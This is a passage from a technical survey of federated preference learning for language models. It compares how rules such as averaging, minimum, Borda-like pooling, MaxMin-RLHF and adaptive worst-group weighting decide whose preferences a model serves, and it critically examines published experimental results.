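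Researchers have studied this effect in general, and *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) calls it minimizer inconsistency. For quadratic losses, *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) derives the exact point to which averaging converges. A developer can recover the pooled optimum by shrinking the learning rate as the number of local steps grows, but each step then makes less progress.

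Parties that take different numbers of steps also distort the result. According to *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020), averaging then optimizes a different objective from the intended one, and the two can be arbitrarily far apart. Step counts easily differ, because a party with more data takes more steps to go through it once. In an example from *FedShuffle* (2022), the outcome weights each party by the square of its data size. For groups A and B, with a small learning rate, squaring would raise A's weight from 60% to 69%, and the model would predict that 63% of people prefer X. *FedShuffle* proposes reducing each party's learning rate in proportion to its amount of data.

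The switch at 30 steps was derived for a one-parameter model, and no experiment here has confirmed it on a language model. Language models have billions of parameters, training on one prompt affects their answers to others, and parties usually stop training long before convergence. Still, engineers normally choose the number of local steps to save communication, and the derivation gives them a reason to check whether that choice also changes whose preferences the combined model follows.

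### Fixed rules and what they assume

When parties send scores, the server can apply a rule to them directly, but most rules require the scores to mean the same thing for every party. Preference pairs fix only the gaps between rewards, so someone has to choose a zero point, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In the table below, each group's rewards for the two answers average zero. Group A gives X 1.10 and Y −1.10, while group B gives X −2.30 and Y 2.30.

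| Rule | Result for X | Result for Y | Winner | What the rule assumes about strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted mean | −0.26 | 0.26 | Y | A unit of reward matters equally to every person |
| Equal-weight mean | −0.60 | 0.60 | Y | A unit of reward matters equally to every party, whatever its size |
| Minimum | −2.30 | −1.10 | Y | Reward levels are comparable, so the server can tell which party is worst off |
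| Maximum | 1.10 | 2.30 | Y | Reward levels are comparable, so the server can tell which party is best off |
| Size-weighted median | 1.10 | −1.10 | X | Only the order of the parties' rewards matters, so an extreme number counts no more than a moderate one |

The minimum depends heavily on the zero point. Subtracting 10 from both of group A's rewards does not change the predictions of what its members prefer. But it makes group A worst off whichever answer the model gives, so X, which group A prefers, now has the higher minimum. The shift does not affect which answer has the higher mean, because it changes group A's rewards for X and Y equally. The mean does depend on the units, which Bradley-Terry fixes only by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

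Srewa and colleagues used the average, minimum and maximum in their experiments. A score such as cosine similarity has the same top value for every country there, so the minimum is easier to interpret than it is with raw rewards, although two countries with equal scores may still not be equally satisfied. A separate advantage of the median is that a few malicious parties cannot move it very far.

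Several of these rules belong to one family. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the rewards r₁ to r_N that N parties give an answer into

(1/α) log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(α rᵢ) ]

At α = 0 the formula gives the plain mean. It approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as α rises towards infinity. A developer can therefore choose a negative, finite α to give extra weight to badly served parties without letting the worst-off party determine the result alone.

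*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows what α does. Half the population gives answer X a reward of 1, a compromise answer Z 0.5 and answer Y 0. The other half gives X 0, Z 0.5 and Y 1. All three answers have a mean reward of 0.5. With α = −1, Z scores 0.50 and X and Y score 0.38, so the rule selects the compromise. With α = 1, Z still scores 0.50 but X and Y score 0.62, so the rule selects an answer that pleases one half and disappoints the other.

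Pooling the labels would hide the compromise, because every answer in the pool beats every other exactly half the time, which gives a reward model no basis for scoring Z higher. Zhong and colleagues therefore record which party supplied each comparison, learn a separate reward for each party, and then combine the rewards. Their method still gathers the comparisons in one place, but federated parties could learn their own rewards locally.

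Park and colleagues justify their family of rules with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. One is the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some reward from a better-off party to a worse-off one must not lower the combined score. Under its usual definition, the principle holds only when α is zero or negative. The example above violates it at α = 1, where an even split scores lower than an uneven one with the same total.

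Choosing α also leaves the problem of units unsolved. With the rewards in the table and each group weighted by its size, Y wins for every value of α because group B's numbers are so much larger.

Zhong and colleagues consider three rules: utilitarian welfare (the mean), egalitarian welfare (the minimum), and Nash welfare (the geometric mean). Under Nash welfare, the winner doesn't depend on the units each party uses, because multiplying one party's rewards by 10 multiplies every option's score by the same factor. But all the rewards must be positive, and the constant that Zhong and colleagues add to make them positive can change the winner. In Park's family of rules, adding the same constant to everyone's rewards never changes the winner, but changing their units can.

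### What pooling does with more than two answers

With only two answers, pooling the labels amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with more answers, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks them by a different voting rule, Borda count, if people compare randomly chosen pairs and the reward model can give each answer any reward. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative.

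Borda count can reject an answer that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose all 600 members of group A rank X first, Y second and a poor answer Z third, while all 400 members of group B rank Y first, Z second and X third. X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%. But Y beats Z by 100% to 0%, so Y's average share is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70% against 60% for X, and Y wins. Without Z in the comparisons, X would have won. Whoever chooses the answers that people compare can therefore influence which one the model learns to give.

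Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons from a mixed population cannot, in general, reveal which answer has the highest average value. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and seriously harms the students who need it. Pooled fitting ranks answers by average value when people's individual deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer. The example breaks that condition because information about the grant matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others.

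They then tested the effect of the rule on real preference data, in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

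Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. When they scored answers by the mean of that distribution, the model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time. Using a value near the bottom of the distribution instead reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This changed only how the conflicting judgements counted and didn't require retraining the model. However, the conflict was between two sets of instructions to annotators, and disagreements between communities may be harder to detect.

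#### When the model contradicts everyone

A worse failure is possible when the reward model is more limited. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. They checked two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers X to Y, X must rank above Y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the model could produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking.

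Bradley-Terry fitting can break both. In the proof, two camps disagree about large differences between answers but agree that one answer is slightly better than a near-copy of it. The large disagreements dominate the loss and determine the feature weights, which happen to rank the near-copy above the answer everyone prefers.

The proof constructs its example on purpose, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice. A reward model that can score each answer separately satisfies Pareto optimality, though it can still overrule a majority, as in the example with X, Y and Z. The result applies most directly to parties that share a frozen network and train only a small final layer. Even in that case, real answers have thousands of features, while the proof uses only two. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the linear model better fits a different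 setting, in which a few written principles replace human voters.

Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that meets both requirements. It gives each answer a point for every other answer that it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward could place there, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The server would need to know only which answer the majority prefers in each pair and where everyone agrees. Parties could provide this by sending vote counts, but unless they all judged the same answers, the server would have to estimate the missing votes.

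#### How much average benefit a rule can lose

Requirements based on rankings don't account for how much people benefit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the trained model. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers X to Y with probability σ(s × (utility of X − utility of Y)). A larger s means that people more consistently choose the answer they value more.

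Suppose s = 5 and 20% of people value X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. X then has an average utility of 0.20, and each other answer has 0.08. When people compare X with another answer, the first group chooses X 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time. X therefore gets almost exactly half the votes, which doesn't distinguish it from the other answers. If there are many other answers, a rule that uses only pooled votes will almost certainly miss X and choose an answer with about 40% of its average utility.

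Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about s/2 for large s. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It searches for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted model. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about s when there is no limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, and their distortion can grow exponentially with s when the model has to stay close.

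The exponential case arises when people mostly compare answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose nearly every comparison sets X or Y against a popular third answer that the reference model almost never produces. Rewards that fit these comparisons well can still rank X and Y in the wrong order, because few people compared them directly. The trained model has to stay close to the reference model, so it cannot switch to the popular answer and must use these unreliable rewards to choose between X and Y. Parties that judge answers from a model other than the reference model could run into this problem.

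We can infer little about the typical loss from these worst cases. The s/2 limit also assumes that the labels carry no information about who gave them, but in a federated setting, knowing which party a label came from provides some. If the 20% who love X formed one party, its reward model would show an unusually large gap, and averaging rewards across parties could give the right answer. This would work only if people in the same party had similar preferences and large gaps came from strong preferences.

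### Serving the worst-off group with MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the average with the egalitarian rule. Their method maximizes the average reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference model:

1. The server starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's labels.
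2. It retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. It measures the language model's average reward for every group and finds the lowest.
4. It updates the language model to raise that group's reward, then returns to step 3.

If the parties are already meaningful groups, such as countries, the first two steps are unnecessary.

Srewa and colleagues take the minimum across groups separately for each answer. With the rewards in the table, that favours Y every time and leaves group A with −1.10. Chakraborty and colleagues instead take the minimum of each group's average over everything the model writes, so their method can divide answers between the groups rather than always favouring the same one. A model that gives X and Y equally often does better under this rule than one that always gives Y, because groups A and B both average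 0.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility result. They compare a model trained on a single pooled reward with a model tuned for one group alone, and prove a lower bound on how much that group loses under the pooled reward. The bound is higher for groups that have more distinctive preferences or make up a smaller share of the population. But matching a model tuned for one group alone is a demanding standard, because no shared model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, can meet it for two groups that want opposite answers.

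The clearest experimental evidence is about the pooled reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then varied the ratio between the groups. At 1:1, the pooled model predicted the two groups' preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. At 10:1, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

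The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF improves the finished language model is weaker. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the model did not have to sacrifice one group's preference to satisfy the other's.

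For the larger test, they tuned Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 then judged how often each tuned model's answers beat those of the untuned one:

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups at 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
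| Single reward, groups at 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the single reward model trained at 10:1, without lowering the majority's. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the MaxMin reward models on evenly divided users, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the gains are between 1 and 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF did better in all six comparisons, which is encouraging, but much of its apparent benefit over the 10:1 model may have come from balanced data.

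### Majority, average or worst-off

Majority rules do not require comparing how strongly different people feel. People also know them from elections and tend to accept them. However, the same minority can lose on every question, and a strong need counts no more than a mild preference. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example would lose a majority vote however much the information mattered to them.

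Averaging rewards takes strength of preference into account and does the most good overall if the units are comparable. That condition is doubtful for rewards learned from preference pairs. Group B wins in the two-group example only because near-unanimity is read as strong feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Averaging also gives parties a reason to exaggerate.

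The worst-off rule protects a group from being ignored, and it suits cases where one very bad outcome matters more than many small improvements. But it can impose a large loss on nearly everyone for a tiny gain to one party. A party whose reward model is badly trained may look worst off by mistake and direct the training. A party that wants harmful answers may also direct it, because a model that refuses to give them will always serve that party badly. Zhong and colleagues let someone outside the method decide which preferences are admissible, and the worst-off rule depends on that decision more than the other rules do.

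Raw reward gaps look like the weakest basis for a decision between groups such as A and B. Rescaling the rewards or using the median avoids treating near-unanimity as strong preference, but both methods then favor the larger group. If the aim is to protect the smaller group, a moderately negative α or Nash welfare gives it more say without giving it full control, but only when the scores have a zero point that the parties accept.

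### Who sets the weights

Standard federated averaging weights each party by its number of examples, so nobody explicitly chooses the weights. Suppose each member of group B labels three similar pairs while each member of group A labels one. Group B now supplies 1,200 of the 1,800 labels, the pooled share for X falls from 54.4% to 31%, and Y wins.

Y would also win if every party had equal weight, since the average of 90% and 1% is 45.5%. Srewa and colleagues use equal weights when they treat each country as one party, so a country's influence does not depend on its population. That protects small countries but gives each of their citizens far more say than a citizen of a large country. Equal weights also let a group gain influence by registering as several parties.

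Researchers mostly leave this choice to others. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given, and describe equal weighting as a normative choice. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine learning systems already make a form of collective decision through their loss functions, often without anyone examining the values involved. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group also uses weights. *MPO* (2025) shows that this max-min objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of rewards in which the weights are as unfavourable as possible. With the rewards in the table, group A gets 68% of the weight and group B gets 32%.

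In practice, whoever configures the server makes the decision, often by accepting the default settings. Hospitals that sign a contract before training could use the contract to agree on the weights, the combining rule and the number of local steps. People taking part through their phones can rarely negotiate any of these.

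## Testing rules that favour the worst-served group

The server can track each party's score during training and give more weight to parties that fall behind, rather than using weights fixed in advance. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) reports an early test of this idea on pooled data, in which Gemma-2B learned from preferences based on a survey of several countries. Compared with ordinary training, giving more weight to countries with poor results lowered the worst country's loss and helped the model rank that country's preferred answers above the rejected ones.

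Srewa and colleagues then designed an adaptive rule for federated RLHF and compared it with fixed rules in two experiments. They published the first in December 2025 and the second, *APPA*, in April 2026. In both, the parties score the language model's answers against PluralLLM's forecasts.

### How the adaptive rule sets the weights

The parties' scores r usually lie between 0 and 1. For each batch of questions, the server takes these steps:

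1. It gives each party the weight α = exp((1 − h)/0.1), divided by the sum of the same expression over all parties. Here h is the party's running history, a smoothed average of its past scores.
2. It calculates a fairness index, which is close to 1 when the parties' current scores are similar. If the index reaches a threshold, the reward for each answer is the plain average of the parties' scores.
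3. If the index is below the threshold, the reward is log[(1/N) Σ exp(α × r)], where N is the number of parties and the sum runs over them.
4. It updates the language model, then moves each party's history a fifth of the way towards the party's average score in this batch. A history of 0.50 followed by an average of 0.60 becomes 0.52.

The first step is a reversed softmax. An ordinary softmax gives the largest weight to the largest number, so applying it to 1 − h gives the largest weight to the party with the lowest history value h.

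Suppose three parties have histories of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 7.4, 20.1 and 148.4, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the parties' current scores equal their histories, the reward is log[(1.03 + 1.08 + 1.52)/3], or about 0.19. The server rescales the rewards in each batch before using them, so their absolute size matters less than how strongly each party's score affects them. The worst-served party has nearly 90% of the total influence, while the parties with histories of 0.7 and 0.8 have about 9% and 3%.

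The rule is much gentler when the parties are close together. A party whose history is 0.02 below another's gets only 22% more weight.

The formula resembles the family of rules from Park and colleagues, in which a negative α favours badly served parties. Here every α is positive, so only the histories protect those parties. When two parties have equal histories, the adaptive rule slightly favours inequality, which breaks the Pigou-Dalton principle. An answer that scores 0.6 with both parties gets a reward of 0.300, while one that scores 0.9 with one and 0.3 with the other gets 0.311.

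### What the fairness index misses

For each question, the server divides the standard deviation of the parties' scores by their mean to get a ratio, C. The index is 1/(1 + C²), averaged over the questions. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives an index of 0.97. In their original test of PluralLLM, Srewa and colleagues calculated the index from each group's average score instead. The question-by-question version is better because it also falls when different groups are badly served on different questions.

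Even so, a high index can be mistaken for near-equality when one party is served much worse than the others. The index is 0.97 when one of three parties scores a third lower than the other two, and 0.995 when one of 20 parties scores 0.6 and the rest score 0.9. The threshold was 0.9 in the December experiment and 0.99 in *APPA*, so in the 20-party case both versions of the rule would switch to the plain average and stop giving the badly served party extra weight.

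The index also depends on the scale of the scores. If 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 are cosine similarities, *APPA*'s rescaling turns them into 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, which raises the index from 0.970 to 0.994 although the answers have not changed. The index can also be 1 when every party scores badly, so it means little without the average and worst-group scores.

### One model and four rules

In the December experiment, each country in Pew's global survey was one party. The survey had 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. Srewa and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2B on the countries' combined answers, then trained it with PPO under the adaptive, minimum, average and maximum rules. In one task, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. In the other, it ranked the options by popularity. Six measures served as rewards, three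 for each task:

- **Wasserstein distance** is how much probability has to move, and how far along the list of options, to turn the model's percentages into the country's.
- **Cosine similarity** and **KL divergence** compare the same two sets of percentages in other ways.
- **Kendall's tau** checks, for every pair of options, whether the model and the country put them in the same order.
- **The Borda score** gives credit for each option in exactly the right position. With four options, the positions are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points out of 10. This is a different quantity from the Borda count used in voting.
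- **Exact match** is 1 if the whole ranking is right and 0 otherwise.

On the percentage task, training with the Wasserstein reward reduced the average distance from 0.10 to 0.05 under the adaptive, minimum and average rules, and to 0.03 under the maximum rule. The distance for the worst-served country was 0.07 under the maximum rule and 0.06 under the other three. The fairness index was 0.98 or 0.99 in every case.

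The adaptive and average rules gave the same results to two decimal places on many measures, with both the Wasserstein and cosine rewards. With the Wasserstein reward, for example, the worst country's Kendall score was 0.21 under both rules, compared with 0.34 under the minimum rule and 0.43 under the maximum rule. The results almost certainly match because the adaptive rule switches to a plain average when the index is above 0.9. Before PPO began, the index was already 0.98 for Wasserstein and 0.97 for cosine similarity, so the adaptive rule would have been a plain average from the start. Srewa and colleagues recommend combining the adaptive rule with these two rewards, which in this experiment amounts to recommending the average.

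With the KL reward, the index started at 0.88, so the adaptive weights could take effect. The worst-served country's Wasserstein distance (lower is better) was 0.07 under the adaptive rule, 0.06 under the average and 0.05 under the maximum.

The paper's formulas also leave some doubt about what the minimum and maximum rules did. The formulas define the Wasserstein and KL rewards as distances, which shrink as the match improves. Training did reduce the distances, so the code presumably reversed their sign. If it reversed the sign only after combining the scores, the minimum rule selected the best-served country.

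The ranking rewards don't have this problem. The table gives the average score, the worst-served country's score and the fairness index, all measured with the Borda score. Before PPO they were 0.50, 0.41 and 0.87.

| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.81 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.88 |
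| Borda score | 0.61 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.91 | 0.58 / 0.47 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.45 / 0.92 |
| Exact match | 0.53 / 0.42 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.83 | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.44 / 0.91 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and index when training used the Borda reward. But it never had the best worst-country score, and with that reward its worst-country score was 0.45, compared with 0.47 for plain averaging. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the results table lists that figure as the average score.

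The maximum rule, which follows the best-served country, had the best or joint-best worst-country score in two of the three rows, while the minimum rule had it in none. Many of the gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the table gives one figure per setting with no error bars, so chance could easily account for this order. The countries' forecasts may also have been similar enough that an answer that suited one country suited most of the others. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may be relatively favourable to agreement between groups, and recommend tests with sharper conflicts.

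### Three models and two surveys

*APPA* raised the threshold to 0.99, so the adaptive weights stayed active longer. It tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on the country survey and on OpinionQA, a survey of Americans grouped by traits such as religion, income, education and political party. Each group counts as a separate party, although one respondent can belong to several groups.

Every model was fine-tuned on the most popular answer to each question, then trained with PPO under the minimum, average or adaptive rule. For percentages, the reward was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) for countries and 1 minus the Wasserstein distance for US groups. For rankings, it was the Borda score. The table shows the average score followed by the worst-served group's score on held-out questions. Higher scores are better.

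| Task and model | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country percentages, Gemma | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Country percentages, Llama | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Country percentages, Qwen | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US percentages, Gemma | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US percentages, Llama | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
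| Country rankings, Gemma | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Country rankings, Llama | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Country rankings, Qwen | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US rankings, Gemma | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US rankings, Llama | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US rankings, Qwen | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

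These results favour the adaptive rule much more clearly than the December results did. It had a higher worst-group score than averaging in all eleven rows and a higher average score in ten. The minimum rule did better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served group on US rankings with Llama and Qwen, but by only 0.009 and 0.007. It was also clearly better in the one remaining setting, Qwen on US percentages, where its average score was 0.823 against 0.780 for the adaptive rule. *APPA* attributes that result to the model's small size.

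The paper's headline result is that the adaptive rule improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That figure comes from Gemma's country rankings, where the worst group scored 0.359 under averaging and 0.461 under the adaptive rule. The median improvement across the eleven rows is about 6%. Gemma's worst-group score on that task was 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so the adaptive rule's gain over the original model was also about 6%.

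The second-smallest model accounts for another misleadingly large gap. 

On country rankings, fine-tuning on the most popular answers cut Gemma's worst-group score from 0.434 to 0.329. PPO then raised it to 0.461, which is a 40% gain from the start of PPO but only slightly above the score before fine-tuning. With Qwen on country percentages, the adaptive rule beat plain averaging by 15%, largely because training with the plain average didn't improve the model. Qwen's average score was 0.730 before that training and 0.726 after it.

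The adaptive rule's higher average scores call for caution. Plain averaging trains the model to raise the average score directly, so if another rule raises it further, the averaging run probably stopped short of what it could have reached. On country percentages, the adaptive rule also changed the weights only mildly. Gemma's worst country was about 0.02 below the average, so its weight would be only about 20% higher than a typical country's. Differences in training may therefore explain part of the gap, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much.

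The adaptive rule usually beat the minimum rule at helping the worst-served group, which is less odd. The minimum rule uses the lowest score any party gives on each question, while the table reports the party with the lowest average over all the questions. A party can have the lowest average without giving the lowest score on most questions, and the minimum rule then often leaves out its scores.

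#### The index and the weakest results

For country percentages, the fairness index was at least 0.999 under both the adaptive and minimum rules, and about 0.969 under averaging. The gap between averaging and the minimum rule was 0.030 for all three models, on both the Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein scores. Separate training runs would rarely produce such a constant gap, and *APPA* doesn't explain it. In the December experiment, averaging with the KL reward had an index of 0.99 for Wasserstein and cosine scores on the same survey. Until someone explains the gap, the index is weak evidence that the adaptive rule treats countries more equally than averaging does.

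The US groups differed most on rankings, where the adaptive rule helped least. The adaptive rule had the highest index of the three rules for every model (0.70 to 0.72), but the worst-served group still scored between 0.23 and 0.32. A random ranking of four options scores 0.25 on average, although the number of options in the survey varies. For Gemma and Qwen, the worst-served group scored slightly higher before PPO (0.318 and 0.239) than under the adaptive rule.

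*APPA* also charts scores for selected groups, which look better than the overall results. Gemma scores 0.88 to 0.89 for all eight countries in the chart, but it averages 0.861 over all countries and scores 0.843 for the worst-served one. The chart therefore leaves out the country that the adaptive rule is meant to protect.

### Forecasts as stand-ins for people

Both experiments use PluralLLM's forecasts as the target in training and as the standard in the final test. *APPA* explains that each country answered only some of the questions and PluralLLM can fill the gaps. But the final test then cannot reveal mistakes the model learned from PluralLLM. If PluralLLM makes countries look more alike than they are, the index will also be too high. Srewa and colleagues could check for this by scoring the finished models against the published survey answers where these exist.

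Both papers leave open-ended tasks, such as writing code, to future work.

A more basic limit is that the model gives every party the same forecast, because the prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose and names no country. Suppose 90% of group A and 1% of group B prefer X to Y. A forecast of 45.5% for X is equally far from both, so each group gets a Wasserstein score of 0.555 and the fairness index is a perfect 1. On the Jensen-Shannon score, a forecast of about 40% gives each group roughly 0.79. Gemma's worst-served country scored 0.843 on the same measure, not far above the score these two almost completely opposed groups could both receive.

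No combining rule can improve the Wasserstein result for both groups. For any forecast between 1% and 90%, the two groups' scores add up to 1.11, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. To serve both better, the model would need an input that identifies which group it is answering.

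## Giving parties their own models instead of one shared model

A model can serve groups A and B better if each group keeps some parameters of its own. Suppose the groups share most of the model, but each trains a private correction to the reward gap between X and Y. After tuning with a small β, members of A nearly always get X and members of B nearly always get Y. This matches the preferences of 936 of the 1,000 people (540 in A and 396 in B), compared with 544 for a single model that always gives X. The other 64 disagree with most of their own group, so they nearly always get the answer they like less.

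Researchers call a model steerable if someone can set it to reflect a particular viewpoint. In the federated versions, each party's own part can be an adapter, the model's last layer, a short list of numbers, or a full copy of the model that the party tunes at the end.

### A private adapter on a shared base

Most federated systems freeze the base model and share the adapters. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) instead shares changes to the base model and keeps each party's adapter local. In its method, pFedDPO, each party adds its own stored adapter to the shared base and takes a few DPO steps that change both. The party then sends only the change in the base to the server, which averages these changes.

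Each party's adapter is meant to learn whatever is specific to that party. Once group A's adapter fully reflects A's preference for X, A's labels no longer pull the shared base towards X, and likewise for group B and Y. The base can then learn what the parties have in common.

Jiang's earlier bound for FedDPO contains a term that grows with the differences between the parties' gradients. In the bound for pFedDPO, that term includes only the differences that a fully trained adapter cannot absorb, but there is an extra term for adapters that are not fully trained. This improves the bound only under certain conditions. An adapter on the attention layers cannot remove disagreement that affects other layers, and the proof that the differences shrink assumes that the parties' adapters work in similar directions.

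As in Jiang's earlier experiments, five parties with 120 pairs each trained DistilGPT-2. On Reddit comments ranked by users' votes, pFedDPO's gradient norm ended at about 0.02, compared with 0.2 for FedDPO, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at about 80% against 82%. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the paper reports accuracies of 95% for pFedDPO and 92% for FedDPO, but elsewhere it reports an average across parties of 90 to 92% for pFedDPO.

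These results provide little evidence about personalization because Jiang and Sarkar divided the pairs at random, so the parties had no systematic disagreement for the adapters to learn. The accuracy figures also come from the training pairs, so they measure how well each model fitted its data, not how well it would predict new preferences.

Sharing the base also requires sending a lot of data. Each party sends all 82 million parameters, or about 330 megabytes, every round. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it would be 28 gigabytes.

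### A private output layer and a second reward

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base model frozen and shares a LoRA adapter, as most systems do. Each party privately trains the model's output layer, which turns internal representations into word probabilities, and a small adapter just before it. With DistilGPT-2, a party trains about 39 million parameters but sends only 0.3 million.

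The reward that DPO derives from the model's own probabilities can rank answers poorly when they differ from the training pairs, and FedPDPO tries to fix this. Zhu and colleagues therefore give each party a private reward head, a small network that reads the model's internal representation of an answer and outputs a score. The training loss is −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = implicit gap + w × s × (head's score for the preferred answer − head's score for the rejected one)

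The implicit gap is the usual DPO gap before multiplication by β. The factor s scales the head's scores to the same average size as the implicit gaps, and w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training.

Suppose the implicit gap is −1, so the language model favours the wrong answer, while the head's scores differ by 0.4 in the right direction. With s = 5 and w = 1, Δ is −1 + 2 = 1, so the pair counts as correctly ranked in the loss. This could weaken the correction to the language model. However, the head also trains the internal representations that the language model uses. On film reviews with ten parties, removing the head cut accuracy from 85.2% to 81.9%, even though the test used only the language model's own probabilities.

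The table compares FedPDPO with FedDPO and with the best of four other personalized methods on held-out pairs. Zhu and colleagues ran each test five times, and the results varied by about 0.3 points or less.

| Test | FedDPO | Best other personalized method | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 parties | 82.7% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Film reviews, 10 parties | 76.5% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Secure code, 3 parties | 93.5% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
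| Secure code, 11 parties | 84.1% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Three different datasets, one per party | 68.3% | 70.6% | 73.4% |

FedPDPO performed best in every test, but no test included parties with opposing values. In the film test, every party preferred the positive review, and they differed only in how easy their pairs were to rank. In the code test, every party preferred the secure program, and they differed in programming language. Each party's private part of the model may therefore have learned the party's subject matter instead of its values.

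FedPDPO's parties also made an extra pass through their data in each round to train the private parts. The comparison doesn't include parties that train entirely alone. This matters in the last test, where each party had about 9,000 to 12,000 pairs and might have done well without the others.

### A short code for each party's tastes

A person with a few dozen preference pairs needs something smaller than the private output layer a hospital can store and train. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed FedVPA-GP, which describes each party with a latent variable z, a list of 32 numbers. Their paper, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

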